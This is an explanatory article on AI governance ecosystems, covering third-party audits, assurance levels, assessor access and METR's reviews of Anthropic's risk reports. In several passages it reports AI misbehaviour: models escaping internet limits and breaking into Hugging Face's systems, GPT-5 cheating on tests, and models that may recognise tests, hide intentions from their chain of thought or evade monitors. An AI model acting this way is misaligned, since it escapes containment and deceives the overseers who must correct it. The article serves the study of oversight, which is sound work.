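# AI governance ecosystems: third-party assessment, standards and shared infrastructure

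## What a governance ecosystem is and why company compliance falls short

An AI governance ecosystem is the set of outside assessors, standards bodies, regulators, information channels and shared resources that together check and improve how companies manage the risks of AI. It serves people outside AI companies who have to decide whether to buy, insure or allow those companies' systems. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, describes the goal as justified trust, meaning trust that someone can show is well founded. The idea applies to all AI, though much of the recent argument concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and the few companies that build it.

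Suppose such a company announces a new model and says its own tests show the model is safe to release. A hospital wants to use it to summarise patients' notes, an insurer has to decide whether to cover the hospital's mistakes, and a regulator answers to the public for the company's conduct. All three have read the same announcement, but each needs to know something different about whether the model is safe.

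The hospital has to find out how often the system drops or invents a clinical detail, on notes like its own, with its own staff reading the output. The company's tests cannot show this, because the company never ran the model on those wards. An independent testing firm could measure it, and if the product counts as a medical device, a regulator such as Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also has a role. Resaro writes in *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* that buyers have no reliable, independent basis for knowing whether a system will perform as promised, and that good vendors cannot prove they are better than weak ones. Resaro sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its partner on the project, Partnership on AI, writes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* that organisations that deploy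 AI seldom hire independent assessors.

An insurer needs to know how often losses will occur, how large they will be, and whether they will all arrive at once, since one fault in a widely used model could hit every customer in the same week. To estimate these risks, it needs figures it can compare across developers. An auditor who examined several developers by the same method could supply some of those figures. Without them, some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

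The regulator has to know whether the company follows the law and its own published safety policy. Customers cannot see much of the evidence, including who could copy the model, how staff use it internally, and whether a manager overruled a warning. An auditor with access or a government body therefore has to look inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems those tests found.

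Each of these readers can trust an AI system too much or too little. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates trust from trustworthiness for this reason. A hospital can harm patients by trusting an unreliable system, or give up a useful tool by distrusting a reliable one. Outside checking should reduce both errors, which is why its advocates include people who want AI adopted faster.

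### The basic terms

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) shows the problems that arise when people use the terms for AI assessment loosely. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a system to provoke bad behaviour. A company may use it to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad mix of testers who can choose their own methods, or to check a particular safeguard, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. If it runs the wrong kind of exercise, it learns little about the question it wanted to answer.

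The most settled vocabulary comes from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of two international standards organisations, sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, as the AI company did before its announcement. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product checks it, as the hospital does when it runs a trial. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

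Under this scheme, a hired consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC list regulators among the second parties because regulators represent users. AI policy usually defines third-party assessment more loosely, as any examination by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer, so government institutes count.

The other terms describe what the assessor does. An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It might find that the model omits an allergy from two summaries in a hundred, but it doesn't determine whether that rate is acceptable. An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against criteria set in advance and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

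Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, and also the work that produces it. CDEI took its anatomy from accounting, which names five elements:

- a relationship among three parties (the one responsible for the claim, the practitioner who checks it and the user who relies on the result)
- an agreed subject matter
- suitable criteria
- sufficient and appropriate evidence
- a conclusion

The imaginary announcement has a subject and a conclusion but no independent practitioner, and it may never state what would have counted as unsafe. Even audits with all five elements justify different levels of confidence, and some proposals grade them by assurance level.

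Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a standard. When a company issues such a statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration, and they caution that neither kind is a legal guarantee on its own. Accreditation is a formal statement by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. An accredited laboratory can test the hospital's system, but the accreditation covers only the laboratory. BSA, a trade association of software companies, notes in *Enhancing AI Accountability* that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits bodies that certify companies to ISO's AI standards.

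### What the parts do

Assessors are the most visible part of an ecosystem, but they depend on several others.

| Function | What it supplies | A body that does it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Evidence of what systems can do and how they behave | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models |
| Setting criteria | Published requirements to audit against | ISO, whose standard 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI |
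| Checking assessors | Grounds for trusting a certifier or laboratory | ANSI |
| Sharing information | Records of failures that others can learn from | The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported AI harms |
| Supplying common tools | Data, software and computing power for testing | The US National Science Foundation, through its National AI Research Resource pilot |
| Enforcing | Consequences for companies that fall short | The MHRA, for AI sold as a medical device in the UK |

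A gap in one row keeps the others from working. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of testing whether a system discriminates unlawfully. The assessor may need a dataset built for the purpose, and many organisations have none. Without one, even a competent auditor with a clear legal standard cannot reach a conclusion. A precise measurement is also useless if nobody has set criteria for judging it, or if a company can ignore the result without consequences.

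### The argument for outside checking, and the case against it

Most rules on AI let companies check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions, of which 90 allowed self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall in both groups because the instrument offered a choice.

There are reasonable arguments for that arrangement. In 2024, BSA argued that mandatory third-party audits would be premature, though it did not object to voluntary ones. It said that companies' internal impact assessments, which regulators can demand during an investigation, provide effective oversight together with public documents such as transparency reports. Other defenders can point to legal liability, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

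Both sides have a stake in the outcome, so their premises have to be judged on their merits. BSA represents software companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest statement of the opposing view, has many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which carry out assessments.

**Companies know more than outsiders.** Nobody disputes this, and BSA itself relies on it when it points out that a company's employees may already know the product best. Outsiders mainly lack knowledge of how a company uses and guards its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party tests have reached the model through an external interface before release. It cites an incident in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of another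 AI company, Hugging Face. Testing the released product would not have exposed the weak containment that made this possible.

Public disclosure narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A law could force companies to publish more, but each company would still choose the evidence and draw the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports companies publish with new models often leave out how the tests worked, and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. Even with all the facts, people can reach different conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. Using this non-public data, it also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed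 the company's early-warning threshold.

Companies gain from favourable findings. A developer that wants to launch quickly must also decide whether launching is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws a comparison with financial statements, which companies are not allowed to audit themselves.

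Liability is the serious alternative to outside assessment. If a company paid in full for every harm, a false finding of safety would be expensive, and the company would have as much interest in honest testing as everyone else. But several things prevent full payment. CDEI observed that AI systems are so complex that affected people often cannot trace a harm to its cause. People who cannot do so will struggle in court. Courts also need a standard of reasonable care, which is still unsettled for frontier AI. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues list, among the worries developers may have about admitting outside evaluators, the discovery of improprieties that create legal risk.

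Liability is still useful, and it looks more like a complement to audits than a substitute for them. An audit gives a court a benchmark for judging how careful a company was, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to commission the audit.

Internal controls give outsiders less assurance. A well-placed internal audit team can stand up to a product manager and costs less than an outside firm, but an outsider cannot know whether the team did stand up. The standard warning is the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which Brundage and colleagues attribute partly to excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

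But hiring an outside firm does not by itself remove the conflict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes supposedly external assessments in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. With enough control of that kind, the assessment would be first-party under the ISO/IEC definition. So the premise supports independent assessment, which is harder to arrange than external assessment.

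**Much of the evidence is confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise.** This is the main reason disclosure is not enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company is not a neutral judge of what it must keep secret, but a working method for defeating a model's safeguards plainly should not be public. Even if the hospital had a thousand pages of test logs, it could do little with them.

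BSA draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks, and that an audit may require a company to hand over its customers' personal data. These risks are a reason to design access carefully, but they don't show that outside evaluation should be ruled out. Evaluators could, for instance, work on the company's premises under supervision, with limits on what they can take away.

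A regulator could do the reading instead. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests, and Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. The British and American institutes show that some governments do have the expertise. Confidentiality creates a need for trusted expert readers but does not settle who should employ them.

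**Lessons from one company's failure benefit every company in the industry.** Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Suppose that investigating and publishing a near miss costs a company *c*, and that the lesson is worth *b* to each of *n* companies, including the one that publishes. The company gains from publishing only if *b* > *c*, while the industry gains if *nb* > *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, a self-interested company stays silent even though publishing would benefit the group. For example, if there are five companies, the lesson is worth $1 million to each, and publishing costs $3 million, the group forgoes a gain of $2 million. Embarrassment and legal exposure raise *c*, and the company doesn't count the public's share of the benefit.

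Companies supply some of this good voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has published initial best practices. Companies also have a stake in one another's conduct, because an accident at one can set back the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power. The premise is only that they will supply too little. A legal duty to report incidents would help even without auditors, but it would cover only the failures that a company has noticed. An auditor who works across several companies can spot a pattern that none of them sees alone. Brundage and colleagues support this last advantage with reasoning rather than measurements, so it is the least tested part of the argument.

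Together, the premises make a good case that disclosure, liability and internal controls leave a gap. They make a weaker case for requiring audits immediately, and BSA has a point on this. An audit needs criteria and people able to apply them, and NTIA, which favoured more outside assessment, conceded in 2024 that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the technology. Outside assessment also depends on internal assessment, because auditors rely heavily on the company's own tests and records.

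### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of efforts to find bias in algorithms, as researchers saw that outside audits depended on more than good methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues wrote on bias auditing in 2020, and by 2022 they had turned to the conditions that make outside audits possible: access to the model, legal protection for the auditor and institutional legitimacy. Field scans, including one by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini in 2022, found auditors working without shared standards, tools or protections.

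CDEI addressed that larger problem in December 2021. Its roadmap assigned roles to developers, buyers, assessors, researchers, journalists, standards bodies and regulators, and named six areas for development. CDEI also hoped for commercial benefits, citing the British cybersecurity industry, which employed 43,000 people in 2019. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission only the checks that make them look good.

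The NTIA report of March 2024 offered a similar analysis for the United States. It called for more trained evaluators, more public data and computing power, and certification for auditors. It also noted that these aims can conflict, because strict rules on credentials and independence may shrink an already small supply of assessors. In 2025, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still listed quality, skills and access to information among the market's problems.

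By 2026 attention had shifted from individual algorithms to frontier developers as whole organisations. The US government has kept to self-regulation, Duball reported in September in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As part of that self-regulation, six companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

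## What a third-party assessment can establish

The auditors those six companies hire could report very different findings. One might find that a model refuses nearly every request for help with a cyberattack, and another that too many employees can copy the model. A company can do well on one of these and badly on the other, so a finding means little unless the reader knows what the auditor examined.

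### Models, systems and companies

The narrowest assessment covers only the model, meaning the trained network. A deployed system also includes the model's standing instructions, filters and monitoring, and the tools and files it can reach. The hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes would be buying a system, so a test of the model alone could make the product seem less reliable or more reliable than it is. A filter might catch an allergy that the model left out of a summary, or a faulty link to the records database might cause an omission that the test would not reveal.

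An assessor can also examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover its software, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, since a model can do harm before its release. They call judging the whole from one part an abstraction error. When they surveyed the field at the end of 2025, they found that most assessments covered technical systems, often just the model, and few dealt with safeguards or safety culture.

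METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since gone further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR looked for risks from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend.

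Brundage and colleagues give auditors two jobs, whatever they are auditing: verifying specific claims, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, and judging the company's systems and practices against criteria. These criteria may come from the law, good industry practice or the company's published safety policy. An auditor who only verified claims would favor companies that promise little, even though such a company can keep every promise and still be dangerous.

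They would limit audits to harms traceable to what the company did or failed to do: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, and it covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very serious harm. They deliberately left out slower changes, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI. A company could therefore pass the most thorough audit of this kind while its products caused that kind of harm.

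### Producing facts and weighing them

A third-party assessor can do two very different kinds of work, which Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls fact generation and evidence analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong. An assessor who spends a month trying to break a company's filter is generating facts, while one who reads the company's own risk report and checks whether the conclusion follows is analysing evidence. Buck finds it odd that well-known papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two.

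Under Buck's classification, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities, as does a hacker hired to try to break into a company's network. METR analyses evidence when it reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR did both in its own *Frontier Risk Report*.

Buck doubts that one organisation should both run tests and weigh the evidence about risk, because the skills seem so different. Someone good at breaking into networks may not be good at finding the weak step in a long argument about risk. Buck also expects that, once the risks are serious, outsiders will produce only a small share of the important facts and companies will report the rest. The people weighing the evidence would then work several steps away from anyone running a test, and the two groups would gain little from being in the same organisation.

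METR's own record gives some support to the other side. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because it was also supported by METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

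So it helped that METR had its own test results when it weighed the evidence, but another body could have run those tests and given METR the results. Brundage and colleagues allow for this division of labour when they suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

Readers have to trust that an assessor isn't lying about a measurement it reports. They also have to trust its reasoning if it reports that things look fine based on facts it can't disclose. Buck calls the second kind of reporting "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an insult.

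When a company withholds information, an assessor can either give it a low score or make a best guess. Guessing rewards the company for hiding bad news, while a low score encourages disclosure but is harder to believe. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed so little. Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

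### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. Each higher level takes more time and money because the auditor checks more of what they would otherwise assume.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Peak of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
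| AAL-2 | Less of the company's word, thanks to more non-public information | Risks across the company as well | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, with more direct checks | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let a company hide a material fact | The same range, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

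AAL-1 is the lowest level, but it can be described as the peak of current practice because most assessments in 2025 were made once, from the outside, and fell short of it. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first audits to reach that level. For that review, METR read unredacted documents and questioned staff. The near-employee access that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 looks closer to AAL-2, though the level depends on how the auditors use it.

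The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are harder because the auditor has to allow for the possibility that the company is lying. An auditor looking for honest mistakes can accept the company's logs as genuine and check what the company concluded from them. To rule out deception, an auditor must also establish that the logs are complete, that the model being tested is the one in use, and that the company is not running other, undisclosed models. Current methods are inadequate even for small versions of this problem. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next, and METR could not directly verify them. Brundage and colleagues conclude that neither the technology nor the institutions are ready for either level, and they ask philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research and pilots.

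Many readers would never need the highest levels of assurance. A buyer comparing two products mostly wants less uncertainty, but rival developers who had agreed to slow down would need to know that nobody was cheating. Stating the level of assurance should also prevent a misunderstanding common in financial auditing, where the public tends to think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, though auditors promise much less.

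### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose 1,000 AI systems come up for assessment and 20% of them, or 200, have a serious flaw. The auditor passes 95% of the 800 sound systems, which makes 760. If the auditor misses half of the flawed systems, another 100 pass. The chance that a system with a pass has a serious flaw is then

100 / (100 + 760) = 11.6%.

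A better auditor who misses only a tenth of the flawed systems passes 20 of them, and the chance falls to

20 / (20 + 760) = 2.6%.

Suppose a share *p* of systems have a flaw, and an auditor passes a share *m* of the flawed systems and a share *s* of the sound ones. The chance that a system that passes has a flaw is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*). If *p* is 20% and the auditor passes flawed systems as often as sound ones, that chance is still 20%.

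How common a flaw is before the audit matters as much as the auditor's skill. If only 2% of systems had the flaw, a system that passed the weaker auditor's check would have a 1.1% chance of having it. That is lower than the 2.6% chance for a system from the riskier group that passed the better auditor's check. Someone can therefore be right to think a system is safe after a poor audit, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the audit.

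Nobody knows *m* for frontier AI. One way to estimate it is to plant a flaw and see whether auditors find it. In Anthropic's trials of this kind, human and AI auditors examined a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and they caught the behaviour. METR learned little from the trials about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or more sophisticated fault, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. *m* probably also varies with the type of flaw. An auditor might find most of the clumsy flaws and miss nearly all of those that appear only when a model does not think it is being tested.

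### The evaluation boundary

Every finding applies only to the model version, safeguards and tools the assessor examined, and to the uses they considered. These conditions define the evaluation boundary, and the assessment does not establish anything about the model outside it.

A change can take a system outside the scope of an assessment even if the model stays the same. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if it were run inside very expensive software, such as a program that runs it 1,000 times and takes the consensus answer. METR considered this too expensive and impractical to make sabotage likely. Still, a finding about what the model could do depended on how much someone was willing to spend to run it.

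According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and people find new uses for it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as governance in depth, return after a new release or a serious incident, and leave daily changes to automated monitoring. In 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access they needed to reassess them.

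A company can try to define an assessment's scope broadly enough to cover later models, but extending the finding to a new model still takes evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of catastrophe through sabotage, and they set out which future models the argument would also cover. METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within that scope, but it relied on redacted details of how that model differed from its predecessor.

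An assessor could also ask whether a company is on track to handle the risks of later models. Buck points out that the risk at any given moment will probably stay inconsequential until shortly before it becomes severe, so reassuring findings give little warning. But judging a company's preparedness requires assumptions about how AI will develop, which are much more contentious than test results.

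### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its eight main claims form roughly three lines of defence. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The second is that they are unlikely to have dangerous tendencies that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. The third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

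Anthropic said it was only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophe if a model had a hidden fault that showed up everywhere. It also listed ways its argument might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions.

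Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if one existed. In the terms of the invented example, a company whose methods would return "low" for both safe and unsafe models has an *m* close to 1, so its finding barely changes the starting estimate. The reviewers also saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reporting this was probably the most useful thing they did for outsiders,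 who could not have learned it from the published report.

Because the reviewers had only one document, they could not try to evade the monitors, question the staff who ran them, or look for incidents that Anthropic had failed to record. They could tell that some examples were worrying, but had no independent way to find out how typical those examples were.

METR's 2025 pilot review, which took about two months, had gone deeper. METR staff saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from its alignment tests. They also had permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. They asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability or penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought.

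Anthropic first replied to the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied on being able to read the model's reasoning, and a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply learn not to write them down.

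Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish the answers themselves.

The process removed some of METR's objections as it went along. An earlier draft of its review had listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, and the final version had three and nine. The three significant ones that remained were:

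- The model might hide bad aims without ever reasoning about them in writing, so a clean chain of thought proved less than Anthropic supposed.
- The model might recognise alignment tests and behave well in them, again without any written sign.
- Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for the model.

METR did not think any of these overturned the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was low and judged the evidence as a whole rigorous enough to support that.

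METR has reached a similar conclusion in each review since, while relying less and less on Anthropic's own arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak, and gave weight to the weeks the model had already been in use without an incident. The May review found the evidence on automated research inadequate, and the October review was harsher still. The reviews differ in subject and access, so they are not strictly comparable. But METR's agreement now depends heavily on the limits of the models' capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those limits are receding and that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once models are capable enough, METR will have to rely on the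 safeguards and alignment evidence that it has so far found unconvincing.

### Is the science ready for audits?

Some assessors think people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false and an agreed method for checking it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that neither exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned in training how to score well on them. Even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable, because nobody knows how suddenly AI might start to speed up its own development.

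If she is right, an audit could do harm by making a guess look certified. METR's October review largely supports her view, since the reviewers could not reach a confident conclusion either way from the available evidence.

Assurance levels only partly address Cotra's complaint, which is about the measurements. An auditor who reports at AAL-1 discloses that it relied on the company's word, so readers can discount the result accordingly. But the levels mostly indicate how much the result depends on trusting the company. An auditor could have complete access to a perfectly honest developer and still have no valid test for a model's hidden tendency to deceive.

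Audits cover much more than loss of control. Security specialists have long experience of testing whether outsiders can break into a network. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own release policy by reading records and interviewing staff, which requires no new science. There is reason to be modest about what an audit can establish on loss of control, the part that worries many researchers most.

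Outside reviewers have also found errors without needing a settled way to measure alignment. METR prompted Anthropic to correct what it had said about training pressure, and later caught a miscounted survey answer.

Cotra still wants outsiders involved, but she wants them to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence. They would work as scientists do, forming a hypothesis about the risk, testing it in several ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then see what works in enough detail to copy it. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one, which is nearly impossible from a verdict alone. Cotra concedes that limited staff time and the need to protect companies' secrets will keep the published evidence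 incomplete. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

Secrecy is the harder limit. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most, which Cotra had hoped to avoid.

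## What assessors are allowed to see

METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, but most outside assessors have worked with far less, often only the ability to query the finished model shortly before its release. The access a company grants limits what assessors can conclude, and it ranges from the public product to nearly what an employee has.

### The scale of access

| Kind of access | What an assessor can learn | What stays hidden |
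|---|---|---|
| Public product | How often the hospital's summaries leave out an allergy | What the model would do without its filters |
| Query access (an interface for sending many prompts automatically) | How the model scores on a large set of tasks | Whether a low score means the model could not do the task or did not try |
| Access without safeguards | What help the model could give an attacker who got past the filters | How hard it is to get past them |
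| Model internals (the network's weights and its activity as it runs) | Whether the model registers that someone is testing it | Which part of its training taught it to |
| Training records and internal documents | Whether training penalised the model for writing about deception | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff interviews | Which worries never reached the risk report | Whether the employees remember correctly |
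| Employee-like access | Whether the company's records show a model evading its monitors | Whether a model did something that nobody recorded |

Access to a model's raw chain of thought falls between query access and access to internals. An assessor can read the chain of thought through an ordinary interface, but only if the company enables it. METR could read it when testing OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer went through the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also made METR more confident that GPT-5 was not deliberately underperforming on the tests, which the scores alone could not have shown.

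GPT-4 is an older example of how missing access limits an assessment. The group that became METR tested the model without access to the version OpenAI later released and without being able to fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task). According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group would have needed the released version and the ability to fine-tune it for anyone to reliably judge whether it had dangerous capabilities.

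Companies also mix kinds of access, so a short assessment can include a kind listed far down the table. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR based its assessment mainly on that material and on known trends, supplemented by its own small set of tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. A reader who knew only that METR had "tested the model before release" would probably imagine a more independent assessment.

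### Why testing the finished model is too late

A company trains a model over a long period, saving versions called checkpoints, and its staff often start using the model well before the public can. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the last checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against the people who control them), was seeking an embedded role when it published this, so it stood to gain from the argument.

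But the argument holds up well. A misaligned model could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, months before anyone outside can use it. A test at release would come too late to prevent either. It would also leave out everything around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all internal uses and how staff respond to alarms. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

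Training records help with the last of these problems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Apollo and OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly put the preferences of whatever grades them ahead of a user's instructions. An assessor with a series of checkpoints can see when that tendency appeared and look for the rewards that encouraged it. With only the final checkpoint, the assessor can't trace the change, and the model may by then have learned to hide the tendency.

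The finished model still needs testing, because that is the version the hospital would use. But those tests cannot cover the period when, according to Apollo, some of the most severe risks arise.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to admit teams of these evaluators permanently and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

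Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and that METR has too few staff for the job. The point about authority is correct, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas everything METR sees at Anthropic depends on the company's continuing consent.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR internal access. Six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with the company as evaluators. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according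 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore say that a risk is high, but it may have to leave out some of the reasons.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of each pilot.

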